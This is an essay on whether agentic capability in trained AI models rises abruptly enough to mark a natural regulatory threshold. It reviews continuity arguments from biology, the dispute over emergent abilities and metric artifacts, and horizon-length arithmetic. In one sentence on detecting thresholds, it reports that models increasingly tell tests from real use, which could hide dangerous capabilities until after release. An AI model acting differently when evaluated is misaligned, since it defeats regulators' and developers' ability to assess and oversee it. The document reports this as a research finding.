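# Whether agency in trained AI models appears abruptly enough to mark a natural threshold

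## The question, and what would count as a natural threshold

Agentic capability is the ability of an AI system to plan, use tools and keep pursuing a goal over many steps with little human direction. Planning means choosing present steps because of a later outcome that the system represents. Tool use means calling an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and using what it returns. Persistent goal pursuit means keeping to one goal through long tasks, obstacles and distractions. A government that wants stricter rules for highly agentic systems has to set a threshold for which systems count.

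Some philosophers and biologists think that any line across agency is arbitrary, because agency comes in degrees, from bacteria that follow chemical gradients to humans who plan, and no step along the way is big enough to mark where agency begins. A possible reply to this continuity argument is that trained AI models might cross a real gap even if organisms never did. If planning, tool use and goal pursuit appeared suddenly as developers made models larger or trained them for longer, regulators could draw their line in that gap. That line would be a natural threshold, meaning one placed where the system itself changes sharply rather than where a rule-maker finds it convenient.

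### The continuity argument

The argument usually starts with very simple organisms. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, alternating between runs in one direction and tumbles that point it in a new one. Receptors detect nearby chemicals and act on proteins that control the switching. *Grounding cognition*, a paper on control mechanisms in biology, describes a system that works across five orders of magnitude of concentration and also responds to the cell's energy status and to other bacteria nearby. The result is chemotaxis, movement toward conditions that favour growth and away from those that threaten survival.

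Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, lists eight capacities that well-studied bacteria have in some form: sensing, valence (treating a stimulus as good or bad), behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, combining signals into a decision, and communication. Lyon also compares broad biological versions of such capacities with narrow human ones. Anticipation in the broad sense means changing behaviour based on what usually comes next, and the human version includes planning. Motivation in the broad sense consists of implicit goals that arise from the conditions of survival, whereas human goals can be explicit to the person who has them. Lyon follows Darwin's principle that biological functions differ "in form but not in kind". If that is right, two of the three components of agentic capability have precursors in a single cell.

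The biologist Michael Levin makes the fullest case against a sharp threshold. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin 2022) rejects any "bright line" between true cognition and mere physics. Levin argues that it is implausible that parents without true cognition once had offspring with it, or that an embryo without preferences turns at some moment into an animal that has them. Engineering strengthens the case because biologists can couple living cells to robotic parts. Every mixture is possible between a human brain that drives a few assistive devices and a robot with a few human brain cells, and no percentage stands out as the place where agency starts. In an interview with Thought Economics, Levin called the continuum the null hypothesis and put the burden of proof on anyone who claims sharp categories.

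*Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) ties the degree of agency to the number and depth of the nested levels of structure inside the agent. The number of levels increases in whole steps, so an account like this one is graded but not perfectly smooth.

Not all biologists accept the lower end of the scale, as Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026) reports. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks that all living organisms can act as causes in their own right, and that sorting them into agents and non-agents by fixed criteria is unhelpful. The philosopher Samir Okasha suspects that "agency" is often a fancy name for flexible behaviour. The theoretical biologist James DiFrisco regards agency as a psychological concept for discussing intentions and deliberation, and in 2025 DiFrisco and Richard Gawne called biological agency "a concept without a research program".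 The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work they criticised, answers that agency as she means it involves no conscious desire or intention and can be tested. Part of the disagreement is about where to begin. *The brain is not mental!* contrasts a "biogenic" approach, which starts from simple life and works up to humans, with an "anthropogenic" one, which takes human cognition as the model and works down.

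DiFrisco's position would exclude bacteria from the series, but there would still be no sharp line. Children develop the ability to deliberate over years, so intermediate cases would remain at the upper end.

The argument can be stated without its biology. A series of possible systems connects one that is plainly not an agent to one that plainly is, and each system differs very little from the next. No difference that small can turn a non-agent into an agent. Agency therefore doesn't begin at any particular point in the series, and a line drawn at any point is arbitrary.

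The same pattern appears in the sorites paradox, which Mahtani (2018) explains in *Vagueness* with a heap of sand. A million grains make a heap, and "heap" has no sharp boundary, but one can derive from these two claims the absurd result that a single grain is a heap. A missing sharp boundary does not make the two ends alike, so the continuity argument cannot show that a bacterium and a human have the same agency, or that a small text predictor and a system that completes a week's programming do. It can show that no exact point between them has a special claim to be the threshold. That is still awkward for legislators, who need an exact point to write a legal rule.

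Levin also allows for a reply, since he grants that there are "great transitions" in cognitive capacity and says only that nobody has shown them to be binary, or rapid relative to the lifetime of an individual agent. That claim is about the current evidence, most of which concerns organisms. He also holds that experiments, not definitions, must settle how much agency a system has. A sudden rise of agentic capability in trained models would be the kind of evidence he asks for.

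### How a trained model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they have the network predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to improve its predictions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

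A language model's loss is its training error, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Scale means the size of the model, the amount of training data, or the computation spent on training. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, loss falls smoothly and predictably as scale increases, while performance on individual tasks changes much more unevenly. The loss curve is close to a power law, so each tenfold increase in computation removes roughly the same fraction of the error that can still be removed. The curve shows no sign of a threshold, so any evidence that agency appears suddenly has to come from another measure.

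Post-training follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can do this at great volume when a computer can check the results, as in mathematics and programming. For example, a model might try to repair a faulty program thousands of times, and each time the repaired program passes its tests, training strengthens the sequence of actions that produced the repair. Because this sort of reinforcement learning can reward a whole course of action by its outcome, whereas pretraining rewards good guesses about the next token, it is a likely place for planning and goal pursuit to develop.

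Developers turn the model into an agent by adding scaffolding, software that connects it to tools such as a web browser, a memory store or a computer's command line. The model receives a goal and a record of what has happened so far, and writes out an action. The scaffolding carries out the action and adds the result to the record. This loop repeats until the model finishes the task or gives up. Agentic capability therefore depends on both the model and its scaffolding, and better scaffolding can raise it without changing the model's weights.

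The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. A threshold based on pretraining scale would miss gains from either source.

### Three axes along which a jump might appear

"Agency appeared suddenly" can mean several things, depending on what was changing when it appeared.

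Researchers can train a family of models that differ in scale and little else, give them all the same test, and plot the scores against model size. Most of the debate about emergent abilities concerns this kind of plot. In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. As CSET points out, the definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, though Wei and colleagues clearly intended both. The term has since been used more broadly. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some studies call an ability emergent merely because nobody explicitly trained the model for it, which doesn't imply that the ability appeared abruptly.

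A jump might instead come within one training run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and researchers can test each copy. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the best-known case, an analysis of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. In every model with more than one layer, the ability to use earlier text in a prompt to predict later text rose abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A jump during training matters to a regulator mainly if some finished models have passed it and others have not. If every model of any consequence passes it early in training, the jump is real but does not help a regulator distinguish between those models.

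The remaining axis is successive releases, which is the one the public sees. Between releases, a company may change the scale, data, reinforcement learning and scaffolding all at once, and it also chooses which models to release. If it trains a much larger model and releases nothing in between, capability will jump from one release to the next even if it rises smoothly with scale. Evidence from one axis therefore does not apply to another without further argument.

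### Steep curves and true discontinuities

On each axis, a rise can be steep without being a discontinuity. A curve has a discontinuity at a point if its values just before and just after the point stay apart however closely one looks. A steep curve passes through all the values in between, only quickly. The logistic curve is a convenient illustration:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training computation and f the share of tasks that a model completes, and suppose f follows a logistic curve in x with steepness k. The curve climbs from 10% to 90% over a width of about 4.4/k. It is continuous for any finite k, even if it looks like a jump. With k = 20, the climb from 10% to 90% takes only about a 1.7-fold increase in computation. If researchers test models that are ten times apart in computation, most likely every model will land near the bottom or near the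 top, and the plot will look like a step. Researchers could distinguish a steep curve from a true jump only by testing models of intermediate size.

Boiling water is the standard example of a natural threshold. At constant pressure, water's density changes little as it warms, then drops abruptly at the boiling point as liquid turns to vapour. But McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, points out that liquid and gas differ only in degree, since a gas is just less dense, and that liquid can become gas without any jump if pressure and temperature change along a suitable path. So a discontinuity on one path can be absent on another, and it need not mark a difference in kind. Similarly, capability in AI models that jumps when developers increase scale might rise gradually when they hold scale fixed and add reinforcement learning a little at a time.

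Boiling also shows that a change can be abrupt without being surprising, since the temperature at which it happens can be predicted. A slow change can still surprise people if nobody is measuring it.

In physics, strict discontinuities occur only in an idealised system with infinitely many parts. A pot of water has so many molecules that it behaves almost exactly like the ideal, but a neural network has far fewer parts. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) treats sharp transitions as limits that finite systems only approach, and distinguishes them both from jumps caused by the choice of metric and from the formation of new mechanisms inside a network. Experimenters are often less careful with these terms. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists "discontinuous dynamics", "phase transitions" and "phase change" as labels for abrupt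 improvements.

For regulation, it is enough that agency rises over a range so narrow, compared with the spacing between the models developers build, that few models fall inside it. It would be unreasonable to require a perfect discontinuity from a trained model.

### The argument in premises, and five tests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) distinguishes natural boundaries, which rest on a discontinuity or qualitative difference in the world, from artificial or "fiat" boundaries, which people lay down. Smith's *Drawing Boundaries* (2019) defines both terms in nearly the same way. Britain's coastline is the usual example of a natural boundary, and the line between Maryland and Pennsylvania is a fiat one. A compute threshold, a legal trigger set at a certain amount of training computation, is also a fiat boundary unless models change sharply at that amount. The encyclopedia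 treats sharpness as a separate question, so a natural boundary may be somewhat blurred. It also warns that people tend to call boundaries "natural" when those boundaries suit their own interests, which is a good reason to settle on the tests before looking at the data.

The case for a natural threshold in AI can then be put as follows.

1. At some point in scaling or training, the agentic capability of models rises from low to high across a range that few actual models occupy.
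2. Planning, tool use and persistent goal pursuit make the rise together.
3. The rise comes at the same place in all the models that the rule covers.
4. Models above it pose risks that models below it do not.
5. Regulators can tell which side a model is on while they can still act.
6. So a line at that place follows a division among the models and serves the purpose of the rule, and it is not arbitrary.

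On this argument, Levin is right about a good deal. Anyone could train a model of intermediate size, just as a bioengineer could build an intermediate hybrid, so the series of possible systems has no gap. But a law applies to the models that exist. If those fall into two groups with a gap between them, moving the line within the gap changes no model's classification, which largely answers the complaint that the line could just as well have been drawn elsewhere. The gap lasts only until someone trains a model that falls within it.

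Each premise gives a test, and the first is that the jump must occur in the system and not only in its score. An exam that gives marks only for a perfect paper can turn steady improvement into a sudden pass, and a threshold based on that jump would reflect how the examiner chose to mark. A jump that still appears under a different scoring method, or a new mechanism found inside the network, is much stronger evidence.

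The three components must also rise sharply at the same point. Suppose planning rose sharply in fairly small models, tool use after a particular kind of training, and persistence only in the largest systems. There would then be three natural thresholds, and regulators would have to pick one or combine them by some formula, which would again mean setting the threshold by convenience.

The jump must also occur at the same point across models and training methods. Distillation gives reason to doubt that a threshold defined by scale would meet this condition. In distillation, developers train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such examples. A student can thus acquire abilities that no one would expect from its size and training computation. A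 threshold in measured capability would be less exposed to this problem, but the same measured level would then have to mean the same thing in differently built models.

Fourth, the jump must mark a change in risk. The safety report links agency with danger because agents act on their own, which gives people less chance to step in before a failure does harm. This general link is plausible, but it doesn't identify a particular level of agency at which risk changes. Risk also depends on what an agent has access to, how reliable it is, and who is using it. A sharp rise in an ability that adds little to the danger would therefore be a natural boundary in Smith's sense but a poor choice for a legal threshold.

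Last, regulators must be able to detect the jump in time. CSET observes that evaluations can generally show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one, and that simple techniques discovered after training can improve a model dramatically. If testers are poor at elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has, a model that has crossed the threshold can appear to be below it. The safety report adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which could hide dangerous capabilities until after release. A rule that applies before release can't catch a crossing that is discovered only later, when outsiders build better scaffolding.

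## How the choice of score can create a jump

A jump in a capability curve can be evidence of a natural threshold only if the system itself changes abruptly, not just its score. Researchers have argued about which of these is happening since 2022, when many people concluded from a set of steep curves that language models acquire abilities suddenly.

### The curves of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical pattern for emergent abilities, in which performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above it. The paper likens this change to a phase transition.

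One of their curves plots scores on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The models saw a few solved problems in the prompt and had to solve the next one. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation. GPT-3's score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and 13 billion parameters (weights). LaMDA's score did so at about 10²³ FLOP and 68 billion parameters.

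A second curve shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing earns 25%. Models trained with about 10²² FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOP did much better. All these models are several generations old, but the curves are still the usual illustration of emergence.

The MMLU curve has very few points around the jump. In the Gopher family, one of the three that Wei and colleagues plotted, the second-largest model has 7 billion parameters and the largest has 280 billion, and the largest took 43 times as much computation to train. In the Chinchilla family, the largest model took 66 times as much as the second-largest. In both families, the smaller of these two models scored about as well as guessing would and the larger scored better, so we don't know how a model halfway between them would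 have scored.

The scale at which performance rose also varied between models, which counts against a threshold in scale. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM model (62 billion parameters) beat chance but the larger LaMDA (137 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion) did not. They suggested that better training data and differences in design might explain this, and warned that the scale at which an ability first appears is not fixed.

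### From single tokens to whole answers

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed most of the steep curves to all-or-nothing metrics, which give credit only for a wholly correct answer. A continuous metric, whose value changes smoothly as a model's outputs improve, might show steady progress in the same models.

Their derivation starts from the smooth fall in loss. Suppose that the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

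loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The probability p of getting a single token right is therefore

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows. If an answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which changes in direct proportion to p. For an answer of 20 tokens the two scores look like this:

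| Chance that each token is right | Expected number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily from the first row to the last, but the share of perfect answers barely rises at first and then climbs rapidly. Raising per-token accuracy from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about 0.3 percentage points to that share, and raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 15.

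Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. For example, one wrong digit can cause errors in the digits after it. When errors cluster in the same answers, more answers are entirely correct than p^L predicts, so the formula is only an approximation.

The formula can help explain the jump in GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which *Large Language Models and Emergence* quotes from an earlier survey. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer consists of three independent digits, the cube roots of these scores give the accuracy per digit, about 22%, 43% and 93%. Accuracy per digit rose by about 20 percentage points in the first doubling of size and by about 13 points per doubling after that. On this rough calculation, accuracy per digit did not accelerate, and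 the apparently sudden rise to 80% came from the cubing and from the lack of any model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

Substituting p(N) into p^L gives exp(−L(N/c)^α). Increasing the answer length L shifts this curve toward larger models but doesn't make the rise narrower on the logarithmic scale that these plots use. If α = −1, accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% over about a 22-fold increase in model size, whether the answer has 5 tokens or 20. So p^L explains well why progress stays invisible for so long, but a very narrow rise requires either a loss on the task that falls quickly or large gaps between the models tested.

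### The three tests of 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues first re-scored GPT-3's arithmetic. They asked the four models they could query, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing accuracy, performance on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to reach the right answer, and the improvement became gradual.

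They also generated many more questions, because a small test cannot reliably detect low accuracy. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times in ten. On the larger test, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts. This is good evidence that the models were improving even where the curve looked flat, but weaker evidence that the whole curve is smooth, since there are only four models and the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

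The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. If an ability appears suddenly, the jump should show up under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had labelled by hand, exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts its highest probability on the right option and 0 otherwise. For LaMDA, whose outputs were public, Schaeffer's team replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a model's probabilities and the right answer, and the jumps disappeared.

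The 92% figure could be misleading. If most BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps would appear under them even if the metrics didn't cause the jumps. The LaMDA comparison avoids this problem because it changes only the score and keeps the models and tasks the same. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that, with so many combinations of task, metric and model family, chance alone could produce some apparent jumps.

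In the third test, they set out to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several handwritten characters in a row without a mistake, and so did an older type of image network with handwritten digits.

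The vision experiments prove that a metric can produce a jump without any sudden change in the network, but not that metrics produced every published jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out real emergent abilities in language models.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Jason Wei responded with counterexamples in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. One is the task of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet into ordinary spelling, where LaMDA's loss on the correct answer has a large kink even though loss is a continuous metric. Wei also showed tasks on which several partial-credit metrics from BIG-Bench rise at the same point as exact match.

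The partial-credit metrics give his case little support. BLEU, one of the partial-credit metrics in BIG-Bench, compares sequences of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four results, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU and another partial-credit metric, ROUGE-L-Sum, and found that both fall sharply when the error rate per token rises only slightly. A jump under BLEU may therefore have the same cause as a jump under exact match.

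The kink in the loss is better evidence, but it is only a change of slope, seen on one task in one family of models. Wei and colleagues also examined the loss on six supposedly emergent BIG-Bench tasks in 2022. On all six, the loss fell with scale even among the small models whose scores were still at chance.

The formula p^L does not apply to multiple-choice tests, because each answer is a single choice. On these tests, a jump can come from a pass mark. Zhao describes this as a continuous hidden score that the benchmark reports as 1 above some threshold and 0 below, so the result can jump although the hidden score does not. This explains a jump on a single question. But a benchmark averages over many questions, and if their hidden scores cross the thresholds at different scales, the average should rise gradually. The average rises steeply only if many questions cross at about the same scale,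 and a pass mark does not explain why they would.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and ran each copy on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss instead of model size, the three models fell on the same curve. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese. Twenty-eight smaller models, each trained from scratch on at most 500 billion tokens, also stayed close to chance on those four.

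Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option stayed flat and then began to rise at the same loss as before. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this was not real progress. A model that always gives 25% to each of four options has a Brier score of 0.75. A model that always gives 100% to the first option has a score of 1.5, which is worse, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may therefore show only that a model has become less confident in its guesses. They suspect that only the largest model beat the guessing score on the LaMDA tasks where the jump had disappeared, though this rests on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled their figures.

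A continuous metric can also mislead. In the 2022 data, Wei and colleagues noticed that on three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong options moved together across the smaller models and separated only at a certain scale, where accuracy rose. A metric that tracks only the right option will show a smooth curve and miss this separation.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) found the same difficulty in five model families tested on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. In its main example, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer, measured against everything the model might write, had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When the correct answer was compared only with the other options, that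 share fell to about 40%. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.4 passes if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but fails if all of it is on one. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore the relationship. This result concerns predictability rather than abruptness, but it weakens the 2023 suggestion that a continuous metric will reveal smooth and predictable progress.

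The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found is therefore the best evidence for a real onset, at least on the two exams. They scored the word problems only as all-or-nothing, and these problems need several correct steps in a row, so p^L could explain those flat stretches. Even on the exams, the threshold is far from a natural boundary. In their formula, performance is zero while the loss is above the threshold and a function f(loss) once it is below. They describe scores as climbing gradually from there, so f starts near zero and the curve has a corner but no gap. A natural threshold needs a range of scores that few models occupy, but this curve allows a model to score anywhere on the slope above the corner.

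The loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other models either, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides text into tokens. Du and colleagues warn against comparing losses across different training corpora. They also could not check the threshold on the two outside model families they examined, because the largest model in one never beat chance on MMLU or the word problems, and the developers of the other had not released copies saved partway through training.

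Following single models through training has also produced evidence of abrupt change under a continuous metric. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability of the correct token stayed near zero and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next, at a time that depended on the run's random starting point.

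### When only complete success counts

Some critics accept the mathematics but deny that it matters. Wei writes that 38 is the only useful answer to 15 + 23, and that giving 37 partial credit for being close would be arbitrary. If only complete success is useful, as with a program that has to run, then a sharp rise in complete successes is a real change in what people can do with a model, even if nothing inside it changed suddenly.

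Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a 2023 blog post, compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost one over a short period. The post adds that reasoning tasks often consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that people may be unable to divide a task into such steps until they have solved it, which would leave no partial score to plot. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), a set of slides from Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group, similarly questions whether the capabilities people care about are smooth functions of the probability per token.

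This objection is right that consequences can depend on complete success. A cyberattack that fails at its last step may do little harm, so a regulator has good reason to count complete successes. But counting this way gives each task its own threshold. On the p^L model, a system completes half of its 5-token answers when per-token accuracy p reaches about 0.87, and half of its 20-token answers only when p reaches about 0.97. A regulator who chose a task of a particular length would get a steep curve, but the choice of task would decide where the line fell. Over a broad mixture of tasks, the success rate would rise gradually because the thresholds differ.

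The formula p^L treats every mistake as final, so it is least reliable for systems that can detect and repair their mistakes. An agent that writes a program, for example, can run it, read the error message and try again, so one wrong token need not ruin the result. Still, agentic tasks consist of many dependent steps, and small gains in reliability per step can greatly increase the length of the tasks that a system finishes.

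### Sharp scores and emergence in the stricter sense

The word "emergence" had a technical meaning in complex-systems science long before anyone applied it to benchmark curves. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell say that a system has emergent properties when its parts become organised so that a new, simpler description can predict its behaviour without the underlying details. Their example is fluid dynamics, which uses bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass to predict how water flows, without needing the position of any molecule. This definition does not require the new organisation to appear abruptly.

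They list five conditions, of which at least some should typically hold:

- a new internal organisation that arises as the number of parts grows;
- a rapid change, such as a phase transition, that calls for a new description;
- compressed internal representations that the system itself uses;
- a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- the use of abilities from one task to solve different ones.

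Abruptness appears only in the second, and even there the change has to bring a new organisation with it.

Either a sharp rise in score or emergence in this sense can occur without the other. A program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing loop, and then work perfectly. Its performance jumps, but Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell would not call the result emergent. OthelloGPT, a small network that other researchers trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, may be an example of emergence without a jump. It formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had made the network larger and its score did not jump. This example is uncertain, because a later study described the supposed board model as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

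They also doubt the comparison with boiling water. Temperature is a single quantity, but the "scale" on the horizontal axis of a capability plot stands for billions of interdependent weights, a vast body of human text, or both. To show that a network has entered a new phase, researchers would have to find an internal reorganisation that coincides with the new behaviour. They cite one study as a possible example, in which a sudden drop in loss coincided with the appearance of an internal structure for grammar.

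Legislators do not need emergence in this strict sense, because a dangerous ability is dangerous whether or not it has a compact description. The strict sense matters for the claim that the threshold is natural. An internal reorganisation would remain if researchers changed the scoring method, and they could look for it in differently built models. A jump in a benchmark score does not have either advantage by itself.

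### The dispute in 2026

Recent papers still differ on this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes emergent abilities as capabilities that appear suddenly once scale passes a threshold, but reports that the suddenness is contested. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues that apparent emergence largely disappears under continuous metrics. It also cites later work that answers one of Wei's complaints, that nobody had used a smooth metric to predict an abrupt one. Using continuous scores, one group made several standard benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests, more than 80% predictable from experiments with 0.01% of the target computation.

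In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues allowed that some abilities may appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the metric. This view fits the evidence best. When performance is plotted against model size, all-or-nothing scoring and wide gaps in size between models explain much of what looked sudden in 2022, especially in arithmetic and other tasks with long answers. They explain the onset on multiple-choice exams less well, and they do not explain jumps in the probability of a single token during training.

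There is now a reasonably clear procedure for deciding whether a particular jump is real or comes from the choice of score. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes re-scoring a benchmark with a continuous metric across models of different scale, fitting a curve to the models that still fail, using it to predict where the all-or-nothing score will rise sharply, and comparing that prediction with the observed jump. The paper predicts that most jumps will result from the pass mark, but it would accept a discontinuity in the continuous metric as evidence of a real one. Zhao adds that the jump should persist when the prompt changes and when easy and hard questions are examined separately, and that researchers should search inside the network for a measure of progress that moves before the score does.

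## How small gains per step become much longer tasks

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's horizon length, the number of steps it can complete without error at a given success rate. Most benchmarks instead fix the length of a task and record how often a model succeeds. Horizon length helps explain how capable agents can seem to appear suddenly even though their accuracy on each step improves slowly.

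As with the tokens of an answer, a model that gets each step right with probability p completes H steps in a row with probability p^H. Setting this equal to the chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Like p^L, the formula assumes that accuracy is constant whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt both assumptions only to build intuition. With s at 0.5, the formula gives these horizons:

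| Accuracy per step (p) | Steps completed at a 50% success rate | Success rate on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% adds 62 steps to the horizon, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 624. When accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the horizon is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model at 99% needs to gain half a percentage point to double its horizon, and only another quarter of a point to double it again. Horizon length can therefore grow exponentially while accuracy per step improves by less and less, and progress would appear to have stalled on a benchmark of single steps.

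On a 100-step task, raising accuracy per step from about 97.7% to about 99.9% increases the success rate from 10% to 90%. But the error rate per step has to fall about 22-fold, so there could be many models with success rates in between.

The horizon grows steeply as p rises, but no value of p below 1 is special. Sinha and colleagues point to sharp growth beyond 80% accuracy, but where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the chart. The curve reaches about a tenth of the chart's height at 90% accuracy if the chart ends at 69 steps, and at 99% if it ends at 693 steps. The horizon becomes infinite only at p = 1, which no real model reaches.

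### Why models fail at a task they can do

Sinha and colleagues also tested how well models carry out steps when they are given the plan and the knowledge they need. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. The plan came as one word per turn, and the model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running sum. The main comparison used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without written reasoning.

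All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Larger models kept going for much longer than smaller ones in the same family. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. The data are also too sparse to rule out a jump between two sizes.

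Under the formula, a horizon of 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of about 95.5% per step, well below what the best model achieved on its first step, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models lost accuracy by turn 100 even when the record was entirely correct, so length alone does some harm. Models did worse as the share of errors in the record rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the record was correct,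 but errors in the record still made them less accurate.

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, did not have this weakness. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with thinking switched on stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than just a likely continuation. It may also help that their earlier thinking is not kept in the record, so they approach each turn afresh. The models differ in behavior as well as scores, but this difference came with a training method, and larger models without that training still had the weakness. The experiment did not include partly trained versions, so it cannot show whether the change was abrupt.

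Reasoning also increased the number of steps a model could perform in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, none of four large models managed more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced these 2025 ones, but the results illustrate the formula well. At s = 0.8, a horizon of 2,176 steps corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step and a horizon of 120 steps to about 99.81%, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points produces an 18-fold difference in length.

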